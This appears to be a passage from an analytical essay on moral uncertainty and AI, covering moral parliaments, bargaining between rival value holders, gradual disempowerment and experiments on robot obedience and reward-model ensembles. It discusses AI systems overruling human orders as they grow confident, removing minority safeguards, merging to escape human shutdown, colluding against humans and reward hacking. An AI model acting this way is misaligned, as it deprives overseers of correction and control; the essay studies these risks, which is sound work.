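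Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that an agent should bargain over whatever plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider both decisions together, so she should. A system that can plan years ahead would have to combine many more decisions, which would help its minority views. But if the system sets its own agenda, it could also weaken those views by splitting the decisions up.

The fallback can matter even more than the agenda. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention one possible fallback, doing nothing if bargaining between the agent's theories fails. Suppose that doing nothing in the valley is worth 0 under both theories. Their method considers only options that are at least as good as the fallback under each theory. Full drainage scores −30 under B, so the system can't choose it with certainty. With a credence of 0.01 in B, it would half-drain the valley with a probability of 85% and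 drain it fully otherwise. As its credence in B approaches zero, this probability falls only to about 83%.

B's power here comes almost entirely from the fallback, and B loses it only when its credence reaches zero. But every other theory with nonzero credence has the same power. If one of them rates every change as worse than doing nothing, the system can never change anything.

### Whose seats they are

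The seats in these parliaments represent the agent's own credences. They could instead represent how many people hold each view, or someone else could guarantee each view a fixed number of seats. Only seats based on the agent's credences automatically disappear as the agent becomes confident in a rival view.

When the valley system is 98% sure of A and seats are allocated by credence, B gets two of the 100 seats and the system drains the whole valley. If the system instead weights the two views by population and 40% of residents hold B, draining the whole valley scores −6 and draining half scores 6, so it drains half. It also drains half if its designers have guaranteed each view half the seats. These last two results stay the same if the system becomes 99.9% sure of A, because the weights don't depend on its credence.

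Seats based on the share of people who endorse each theory are still hard to protect from later adjustment. *Accounting for Context* starts with these shares, then adjusts them to the situation. In its example of a robot choosing between two rooms, 60% of people favour utilitarianism and 40% favour the duty-based view. The robot has little time to predict the consequences of saving the insulin in the left room, so it multiplies utilitarianism's weight for that room by 0.1. After rescaling, utilitarianism has a weight of 0.13 and the duty-based view has 0.87.

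This seems sensible for a small robot that forecasts badly. But if the robot judges its own reliability, becoming more confident in its forecasts would change the weights again. The paper also proves that both of its adjustment methods can turn any starting weights into any others in some set of circumstances. A view held by 40% of people could therefore end up with almost no influence.

The adjustment can even reverse a preference that every theory shares. In a variant of the example, one theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the other scores them 4 and 3. Both rank the left room higher, but the theories' weights differ between the rooms, so the right room wins by 2.61 to 2.2. The paper defends this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. The adjustment is still a weak safeguard for people whose views all favor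 the same option.

Population seats also change when people change their minds. If people learn their views from the AI, as in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled, the seats will gradually come to reflect the AI's opinions.

Guaranteed seats don't have this weakness, but someone has to decide which views get them. A view left off the list has no delegate, just as a hypothesis outside a learner's prior can never gain credence. A guarantee also protects a mistaken view as much as a correct one. If A is right and the system half-drains the valley anyway, it loses 4 points, and it loses 4 more in every similar decision.

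Guaranteeing a theory its seats preserves compromise but removes one reason for the system to ask before acting. If B keeps half the seats regardless of the evidence, the system will half-drain the valley whatever it learns, so it gains nothing from finding out which view is right. Allocating seats by population gives the system a reason to ask residents what they believe, but not to find out whether they are right. Neither arrangement lets a person stop the system, so deference to people requires a separate rule.

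A confident system also has a reason to remove B's delegates. At 98% confidence, it expects 9.2 points from draining the valley and 6 from the compromise, so it expects to gain 3.2 points by ignoring them. Something other than this calculation has to keep the delegates in place, such as a limit on what the system can change or a rule that it ranks above its task.

While it is still evenly split, the system would have a reason to agree to such a limit if it expected its later confidence to be unreliable. If its error rate matched the one MacAskill and colleagues cite for people who feel nearly certain, for example, it would do better to keep compromising. But a Bayesian system expects its future credences to be accurate, so it will usually see no need to bind itself. Its designers have more reason to impose the limit, because they can doubt its whole way of learning.

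Newberry and Ord consider a parliament that meets only once and plans the agent's whole life. Its members would keep the influence they had at that meeting, even if the agent later rejected their theories. But Newberry and Ord think planning a whole life at once is far too difficult in practice. They would instead call a parliament when a decision with serious moral stakes comes up.

Even a single meeting might not protect a minority. If each delegate is sure of their own theory, they will expect later evidence to support it. They might then all agree to give every seat to whichever theory the evidence favours, which would leave the agent free to act on its later confidence.

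### Parliaments made of AI systems

In one design for an automated moral parliament, the delegates represent utilitarianism, a duty-based view and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Each delegate consists of three language models. One drafts an answer to a moral question, another revises the other delegates' drafts, and the third scores the results from 0 to 1. Every delegate revises every rival draft, however little credence its own theory has. The designers also reward revisers for answers that all the delegates score highly.

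However, the answer with the highest credence-weighted score wins. If the credences are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, an answer that scores 1 with the leading delegate and 0 with the others totals 0.98, which beats a compromise that scores 0.95 with all three. With equal credences, the compromise would win by 0.95 to 0.33. This parliament therefore stops compromising when its credences become lopsided, as would any agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness.

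The designers have tested only the scoring, not the bargaining. They gave three commercial chatbots 40 examples scored by people, then asked them to score another 20 answers under each moral theory. The error was 57.3% lower than when the chatbots gave a single score without seeing examples. Some or all of that improvement may have come from the examples rather than from dividing the task among moral theories.

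Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, propose a parliament whose seats don't depend on credence. They worry that AI systems might change their values after meeting a persuasive argument. Their main examples are evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to their truth, so we have no good reason to trust those beliefs. A powerful AI that took such an argument too far might abandon values that people need it to keep.

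Dale and Saad's remedy is to give power to a group of AI systems with different outlooks and let the group act only when most or all of its members agree. The members can affect the world only through their votes. For example, Dale and Saad suggest fine-tuning three copies of GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. A tester would show the models made-up evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. The models would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without being told that the person is hypothetical. Under a unanimity rule, one vote against would prevent the killing.

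Under this rule, a member can block an action even if every other member is certain. How much protection this gives depends on whether the members make different mistakes. Suppose an argument has a one in ten chance of misleading each of three members. If their errors are independent, the chance that it misleads all three is one in a thousand, but if they share the same weakness, the chance is still one in ten. Copies of one model may well share weaknesses, even after fine-tuning has given them different moral outlooks. Dale and Saad suggest also using different architectures and training data.

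Unanimity also blocks good plans. If each member wrongly rejects a good plan one time in ten, a parliament of three approves 73% of good plans, and a parliament of ten approves only 35%. Dale and Saad accept this because they think mistaken action is usually more dangerous than temporary inaction. They give combat and motorway driving as exceptions.

The members might also learn to work together. Debate would make their decisions easier for people to follow, but it could lead to groupthink or secret deals. Dale and Saad suggest having members vote independently, limiting their terms or erasing their memories. They warn that separating the members may not be enough, because some might coordinate by predicting what others will do.

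Human overseers would set the seats in this parliament, since they choose the members and can update them. Dale and Saad suggest that people could also veto some or all of its decisions. To make the approach more competitive, they also suggest training a single AI to predict the parliament's votes and act on them. But no other members could then block that AI if it became confident that the parliament was wrong, so people would have to rely on their own veto.

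## Rival value holders who never doubt their own values

A moral view inside an agent has only as much influence as the agent's decision rule gives it. But rival value holders, like the residents who could block the drainage scheme, have their own power and can use it without doubting their values.

### Two certain parties

Suppose the system in the valley is now certain that farmland matters more, and the residents are equally certain that the marsh does. Each side values full control of the valley at 1, the other side's control at 0 and a half-drained valley at 0.6. Either side can refuse the compromise and fight for control. A fight costs each of them 0.2, and the system wins it with probability q. The system therefore expects q − 0.2 from fighting, and the residents expect (1 − q) − 0.2. Neither side gains by fighting as long as

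0.2 ≤ q ≤ 0.8.

The threshold in this condition depends on how likely the system is to win. It doesn't depend on the system's credence in its own view, so more evidence for that view won't change the threshold.

Doubt would restrain the system further. If it were only 80% confident that farmland matters more, it would value winning at 0.8 and losing at 0.2, and it would gain nothing by fighting even if it were sure to win. As it becomes certain, the chance of winning above which it will fight falls from 1 to 0.8, but no lower.

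More generally, if the compromise is worth c to each side and a fight reduces each side's payoff by k, the compromise holds while q is between 1 − c − k and c + k.

| Value of the compromise | Cost of fighting | Values of q at which the compromise holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Any |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

Strong conviction can still weaken the restraint indirectly, because the cost in the table is relative to the value of winning. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) measures the cost of war the same way. If the system comes to believe that the valley matters ten times as much as it thought, while lawyers and delays cost the same as before, the relative cost of a fight drops from 0.2 to 0.02. The system will then fight if its chance of winning is above 0.62. It will also fight more readily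 if it starts to see any compromise as a betrayal.

Rivals give a system that is certain of its values more reason to compromise than to ask or defer. Such a system has no reason to ask the residents whether it is right, but it does have a reason to find out how strong they are, and what it learns may lead it to stop compromising. Suppose its chance of winning a fight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. It expects a score of 0.55 from fighting and 0.6 from compromise, so it keeps the compromise. If it can find out its real chance first, it will fight whenever victory is sure, and its expected score rises to 0.7. It will stop when the residents tell it to only if they can make disobeying worse for it than stopping.

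### Terms that follow power

Even if neither side ever fights, the terms of their compromise may change. Fearon models two states that must divide something, such as territory. If state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer peace to war under any division that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

In one of Fearon's examples, two people have to divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting would leave each with $30 on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Some acceptable split always exists if the two agree on the odds, don't enjoy risk and can divide the money freely.

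The acceptable splits change as one person grows stronger. Suppose that person can demand new terms at any time. With a 50% chance of winning a fight, they must leave the other person about $30 to avoid one. At 60% they need to leave only $20, at 70% only $10, and at 80% nothing, so the weaker person ends up with no money even though the two never fight.

The weaker side may see this coming and fight while it still can. In Fearon's model of a rising power, the declining side goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. The rising side could offer it everything today but can't make a credible promise to be moderate tomorrow. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from the next period onwards, c the declining side's cost of war, and δ the weight that both sides give each period relative to the one before. The declining side attacks at once if

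δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, the odds are even today, and the damage from war to the declining side would equal the value of two periods of full control. The declining side will attack if it expects the rising side's chance of winning to go above about 0.58. The rising side can prevent the attack by giving away some of its new strength, which Fearon says states have sometimes done. People who share a world with a rapidly improving AI system could be in the declining side's position.

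Overconfidence about strength is dangerous in these models, though certainty about values may be harmless. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy them both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff or hide their plans, as Japan did before its war with Russia in 1904. A large first-strike advantage is dangerous even when nobody is mistaken. If the attacker in the valley wins 85% of the time, each side expects 0.65 from striking first, so neither can trust the other to keep the compromise.

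### When rivals merge

Rivals restrain each other only while they remain separate. *trade or merge?*, an early mailing-list post by Wei Dai, compares two ways for AI systems to cooperate. If they trade, they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions, and they give it everything they own. The post suggests that merging may be much more attractive for AI systems than for companies.

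Yudkowsky expects any group of sufficiently intelligent agents to be able to act as one, even when people try to play them off against each other. This prediction about how real systems would behave needs more support than the fact that they could gain by merging.

Suppose the residents also have an AI system, and it merges with the city's. If the merged system gives farmland a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, it half-drains the valley. Otherwise it gives the whole valley to the side with more weight. Two separate systems would keep the compromise over a wider range of relative power, from 0.2 to 0.8, because either would risk a fight by trying to take the whole valley. The weaker side should therefore insist on a nearly equal weight before it hands over its assets, since it will have no way to do so afterwards.

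A merger could also leave people with less legal protection and less control. Some people hope that rival AI systems will need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws will protect human property. Systems that can merge may have little need for such laws. They may also be wary of merging with a system that lets people shut it down, because those people could then shut down the merged system or change its goals. A system that defers to people might have to stop doing so before others would merge with it.

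However, merging two systems' goals is harder than averaging two formulas, because a neural network may have no separate objective to extract and average. Each system would also gain by exaggerating the strength of its preferences, and it might even change its own goals beforehand to get better terms. Systems that can't check each other's goals have more reason to stay separate and keep some power to resist.

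### A shared system that settles bets

Rivals who do build a shared system may disagree about facts as well as values. *Servant of Many Masters* (Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, 2017) describes an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. Both prefer the second policy, although neither cares what colour the cake is.

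Critch and Russell prove that this holds generally. If no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, by their own beliefs, the system must multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to what the system has observed. After any series of observations, the ratio of the weights is

w₁P₁(observations) : w₂P₂(observations).

Suppose the owners start with equal weights, and the system makes five observations that Alice considered twice as likely as Bob did. The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is then 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, so Alice has about 97% of the weight.

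Bayesian updating multiplies the odds between two hypotheses in the same way, so a shared system can lose its caution much as a single doubtful agent does. In the valley, one observation that favours one side by 2 to 1 gives that side two thirds of the weight, which is enough to end the compromise. Both sides could still agree to this arrangement beforehand if each thinks it has a two-thirds chance of being favoured, since each would then expect about 0.67, compared with 0.6 from the compromise. They can't both be right, though, and if the real chance is one half, each gets only 0.5 on average.

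The side that wins has predicted events better, which may have nothing to do with its values. If the farmers' rainfall forecasts beat the residents' for five years, the system might drain the marsh, although rainfall has no bearing on whether marsh birds matter for their own sake. The winner's forecasts can also be poor, as long as the other side's are worse.

The weights stay fixed if the owners share beliefs, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell also assume that the owners know each other's beliefs, and they leave for future work the case where the owners keep some control over the running system. They note that such a deal helps only if both sides will honour it after the bets are settled. A loser who has kept some power may refuse. A loser with an even chance of winning a fight in the valley would expect 0.3 from fighting and almost nothing from honouring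 the deal.

### When people lose their bargaining power

Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and companies need their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it. States depend on workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse orders, and the population can revolt as a last resort. If AI takes over most work, people lose this leverage, along with the wages that give them influence as customers. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, because firms and states that keep people in charge may lose out to competitors that don't.

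In the valley model, this could end a compromise. At first the residents can do serious damage in a fight because the city needs their labour and taxes. Once machines supply both, the damage to the system might fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and its chance of winning might rise from 0.5 to 0.7. It would then expect 0.68 from a fight instead of 0.3, so it would abandon the compromise even though neither side had changed its mind about the marsh.

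Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need their citizens' taxes less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is untrue of the two Gulf states, whose governments have spent heavily on citizens with little political power. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

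*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, counters that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. Workers may also find it harder to act together. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes platforms that use algorithms to set pay and monitor performance, changing working conditions faster than workers can organise a response.

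People could plausibly lose power in these ways, but that doesn't establish that the loss would be permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. People have the most bargaining power before they are replaced, and they could use it then to secure protections that would be harder to win later.

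A powerful party might also change its rivals' values instead of defeating them. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority support and can pay to shift public opinion. When they are uncertain about the future, they have a strong incentive to polarise the public, and cheap AI persuasion lets them do it faster. Competition can reverse this incentive, because an elite may prefer to unite the public behind its own position to shut out later competitors. In the valley, residents who had come to prefer farmland would no longer resist the system, however much power they had.

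Weaker parties can protect themselves by forming coalitions. In a 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, Beren Millidge compared this with ecosystems, where a species that becomes too common gives an advantage to species with different strategies. Suppose three parties have strengths of 60, 28 and 12, and the chance of winning a fight is proportional to strength. The strongest party would beat the weakest 83% of the time, which is enough to make an attack worthwhile in the valley model. If the other two ally, the strongest party's chance of winning falls to 60% and it keeps the compromise. But the two strongest parties could also ally against the weakest and win 88% of the time. European powers were rivals in this sense, yet they divided Africa among themselves.

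### Whether a divided future is a good one

Rivals block good plans as well as bad ones. Suppose an outsider thinks the system has probability r of being right about the valley. Full drainage then has an expected value of r to the outsider, and the compromise has a value of 0.6 whichever side is right. The outsider should want the residents to be able to force a compromise if r is below 0.6, but not if it is higher.

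Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates how many people should share power if the aim is the best possible future. Including many people allows moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. Most people care about Earth and its surroundings, while a few may care about filling distant galaxies with flourishing beings. If space were auctioned, those few could buy the distant galaxies cheaply, though they would have to share them with anyone who had other ambitious plans. A larger group is more likely to include such people. If one person in 10,000 has the right values and the commitment to pursue them, a random group of 100 has a 1% chance of including one, and a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

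Larger groups can also pay for causes that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on a shared cause as much as a cent spent on their own project. Ten people would gain nothing by pooling their money, but if 1,000 people each contributed a dollar, each would get $10 worth of value. Forethought adds that a lone ruler surrounded by flatterers may reason poorly about moral questions, and that most of the benefit of hearing from equals who disagree comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

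The main drawback of a larger group is that it is more likely to include someone who would destroy what everyone else values, or threaten to do so to extort concessions. If one person in a million is like this, a group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including one, and a group of a million has a 63% chance. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that a single actor could do so much damage. It estimates that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be best overall, assuming they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how common each kind of person is, and Forethought suspects that the best number is higher. The case against letting a handful of people seize power with the help of AI is stronger, because it rests on several separate benefits of having more people involved.

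Rivalry can waste resources even when nobody wants to destroy anything. In a deadlock, each side has a reason to seem willing to wait. If each side in the valley loses 0.05 for every year of delay, it loses as much in a four-year deadlock as in a fight. Rivals may also race. Critch and Russell worry that nations unable to agree on how a shared AI system should behave will hurry to build their own, leaving less time to make them safe. Forethought gives the example of a race to claim resources in space, which could use those resources very inefficiently by most people's standards.

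People with no share of power may gain little from divisions among those who have it. In the essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Joe Carlsmith considers the hope that having many different AI systems would solve the problem of any one of them taking over. If one system wants only staples and another wants only thumbtacks, they may restrain each other perfectly and still produce a future worth almost nothing to people. Carlsmith allows that this might be better than a world with a single such system, but asks how much better.

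The same worry applies to differences between human values. Carlsmith describes two kinds of utilitarian who agree about most everyday choices, though one wants as much happiness as possible and the other wants only to end suffering. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer an empty one. People live together partly because nobody has that much power. Rivals might likewise stop AI systems from pushing their values to such extremes, but it is hard to say why the resulting mixture would suit someone whose values had no influence on it.

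A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay objects that this reasoning seems to apply too broadly. If adding powerful agents with different values were always bad for those already there, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone alive. Yet a person today isn't obviously worse off than they would be in a world of 800 million people, despite having a smaller share of the power. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that any loss of relative power is harmful. It is weaker where the newcomers don't need anything from the people already there, and the reader makes an exception for AI systems that form a coalition against humans.

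Carlsmith concludes that holders of good values need enough power to protect those values, but don't need to rule. Yudkowsky doubts that people will have even that much power. He expects AI systems to become so much stronger than people that we will have nothing to trade and no way to defend ourselves. The systems might then reach a lasting settlement with one another that excludes people.

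## Experiments with simulated learners and groups of reward models

So far, the argument that confidence makes an AI system less cautious has rested mostly on proofs and worked examples. Researchers have also tested parts of it in simulations, where they can measure how often a learner still follows a person's instructions as it learns her preferences.

### A robot that learns from orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that takes orders from a human. In each round, she orders one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action is described by ten numbers, called features. An action's value to the human is a weighted sum of its features, where each weight reflects how much she cares about that feature. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders.

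The human giving the orders is "noisily rational", like the error-prone human in the off-switch game. With the noise parameter β set to 2, she orders an action worth 5 about 2.7 times as often as one worth 3.

Milli and colleagues track two quantities, obedience and autonomy advantage. Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out the human's order. Autonomy advantage is the average extra value the human gets because the robot acts on its own estimate of her preferences instead of her order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can do better than her orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

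At first the robot obeyed almost every order. As it learned the weights, its obedience fell and its advantage rose, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. With these settings she gave the best order only about half the time, so the robot eventually overruled her in roughly half of all rounds. If she made more mistakes, the robot would take longer to learn her preferences but would eventually gain more by disobeying. The off-switch formula gives the same result when a robot's doubt shrinks, but here the orders themselves remove the doubt. The robot keeps using each new order as evidence even after it stops deferring to them.

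The human benefits from this disobedience as long as the robot considers the right features. If some are missing, the robot can't represent part of what she cares about, so it treats orders that depend on that part as mistakes. It then disobeys too often, and she may be worse off than with a robot that always obeys. Extra, irrelevant features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it obeys more than it would with the correct model, but it still eventually reaches the maximum advantage. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

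How the robot estimates the person's weights also matters. Milli and colleagues mostly used maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the person's past orders most probable. A robot using this method obeys the first order it receives if any weights would make that order the best one. Misjudging how error-prone the person is doesn't change the robot's choices, because the mistake multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor. Averaging over all the weights the person might have is the best method when the robot's model is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot obeys such a first order, and misjudging how error-prone the person is can change the robot's choices.

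Some orders are for actions that the robot has no reason to prefer under any weights. For example, if three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on every feature, either the first or the last will always be at least as good as the middle one. Similarly, a system that assumed the value of draining the valley rises or falls in a straight line with the area drained would have no reason to obey an order to drain half.

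Milli and colleagues use this fact to test for a faulty model, though Carey's robot passes the test despite its fault. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if it had received only that order. A robot with all the right features should nearly always match the order, so if the share of matches is clearly below 1, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, compared with a robot without the test, this robot did better when features were missing and just as well when none were.

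The test detects large gaps better than small ones. A robot that knows about only one feature can explain just two of the ten possible orders, those for the actions with the most and the least of that feature. But nine randomly drawn features are always enough to make any one of ten actions the best, so a robot missing only one feature would pass.

These simulations can't show whether a robot would resist correction before it became confident. Each round is independent of the last, so the robot has no reason to plan. Unlike Arbital's AI, it can't foresee its own later confidence. It also has only ten actions, and it can't ask a question or disable a switch. The human makes mistakes at a fixed rate and never reacts to being overruled.

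### A building assistant with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier games had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an AI assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks. Only the person can see the plan for the house. An action scores 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away.

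The assistant's neural network estimates, for each location, the probability that the plan calls for each of ten block types, including air. It also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant then searches possible sequences of moves and scores them by averaging over the plans it considers possible. Considered alone, placing a block is worthwhile once the assistant is more than 50% sure of it. If the block is wrong, breaking it earns the point back, so the assistant has much less reason for caution than a system that might permanently drain a marsh.

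Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only about 3%. Sixteen participants then built houses on their own, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others itself.

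An assistant can therefore be useful while it is still unsure which of a very large number of possible goals the person has. Whether it becomes less cautious as it learns is unknown. The assistant had no off switch and no way to ask questions, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much it helped, but not how its response to correction changed during a build. One way to find out would be to count, both early and late in a build, how often the assistant replaces a block that the person has just broken.

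Two of the assistants used for comparison did hold back. One was trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, but the training failed. Its early attempts were mostly wrong and it never became good at predicting the plan, so it learned to build almost nothing. The other was trained to predict people's moves. It acted only when it was highly confident, and built about 2% of the house. This is closer to the caution that doubt should produce, but nobody measured whether the assistant acted more readily as the plan became clearer.

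The results also depend on a fixed model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Assistants trained with nearly perfect simulated builders did worst when paired with other simulated people. The best models combined planning with imitation of five real people recorded over 18 sessions. Because the model stays fixed during training, the assistant never learns to deal with a person who gradually stops trusting it. Its search anticipates what it will learn from the person's next moves, but it has no shutdown to avoid because the game has no off switch.

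A trained assistant may also behave differently from the ideal player the theory describes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that, even after this work, nobody had found a learning algorithm that provably plays assistance games optimally.

### Reward models that disagree

Developers commonly use a simpler method to teach language models what people want. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

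A single reward model is usually "certain" in Benavoli and colleagues' sense. To get a measure of doubt, developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways of combining the scores. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble. The other rule uses

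mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The invented scores below show how the rules work when λ is 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fools four models | 1 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Fools all five | 1 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

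When only the first two answers are available, the plain mean picks the bad one, while both cautious rules pick the one that every model scores as acceptable. This compromise depends on the models disagreeing. If they all make the same mistake, the cautious rules give the same score as the mean, and all three rules pick the third answer.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some tests they made a quarter of its labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. When they used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or about 75% higher when the labels were faulty. As the number of answers grew, quality never fell under the cautious rules, but it eventually fell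 under the plain mean when the labels were faulty.

When a language model was trained on the ensemble's scores with faulty labels, disagreement among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold under the plain mean but only about 20% under the rule that penalised disagreement. The penalty steers the language model towards answers on which the reward models agree. This protects against a single reward model's mistakes, but low disagreement after such training is weak evidence that the answers are good.

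Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found errors that whole ensembles share. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. On new answers they often disagreed, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked best. In one summarisation test, the answers these ensembles chose beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

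None of these ensembles eliminated reward hacking. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. In another task, summaries doubled in length. The reward models all gave higher scores to these changes, so checking for disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training examples, but that training can push a language model far from those examples, where every reward model makes the same error.

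### When the disagreement fades

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much language models differ in predicting the next piece of a text. Disagreement fell by 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in model size, but the error that remained after pooling the models' predictions fell faster. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by 37% and the remaining error by 53%. Disagreement therefore reflected a growing share of the total error, which is encouraging. It is less clear that the same would happen with values, because a reward model learns from people's judgements, which may be wrong.

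The evidence on reward models is less favourable. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways to measure their uncertainty. It found diminishing returns as the models grew and attributed this to overconfidence in the larger ones. It also found that smaller models were less certain on average, but slightly overconfident when they were certain.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, after an early phase of training, more data had little effect on disagreement among small models that predict text one character at a time. They could not test this reliably on the larger public models. Coste and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of preference data, but they compared the quality of the final answers, not the level of disagreement. It is therefore still an open question whether more evidence about human preferences makes reward models agree on their mistakes.

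In theory, the models in an ensemble can all agree while still being uncertain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that under some kinds of training, every member of an ensemble converges on the same hedged prediction. If five models each gave a 70% chance that residents prefer farmland, a system that measured doubt only by disagreement would have no reason to ask. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes a similar collapse when each member is itself an average of many models. As each average includes more models, the averages become almost identical.

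Shared training has a clearer effect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the longer models train together before splitting into separate copies, the less they disagree. Many reward-model ensembles share nearly all their parameters to save money. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models built on one shared network still scored the same answers differently. But the members of an ensemble can't disagree about an error in the part they share. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble that predicts a robot's movements and whose members share 89% of their parameters. Replacing it with five separately trained models made disagreement about twice as good a guide to the size of the errors.

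Separate training doesn't guarantee different mistakes, though. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models' errors on these legal questions are easy to check, but on a disputed moral question, the same degree of agreement could easily be mistaken for evidence that the answer is right.

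Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of extra judges, where a judge is any model that scores answers. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

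Another experiment compared ways of combining five judges' scores to choose among 32 answers to each maths question. Neither the worst-case rule nor a penalty for disagreement led to detectably better choices than the plain mean. The model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed small differences.

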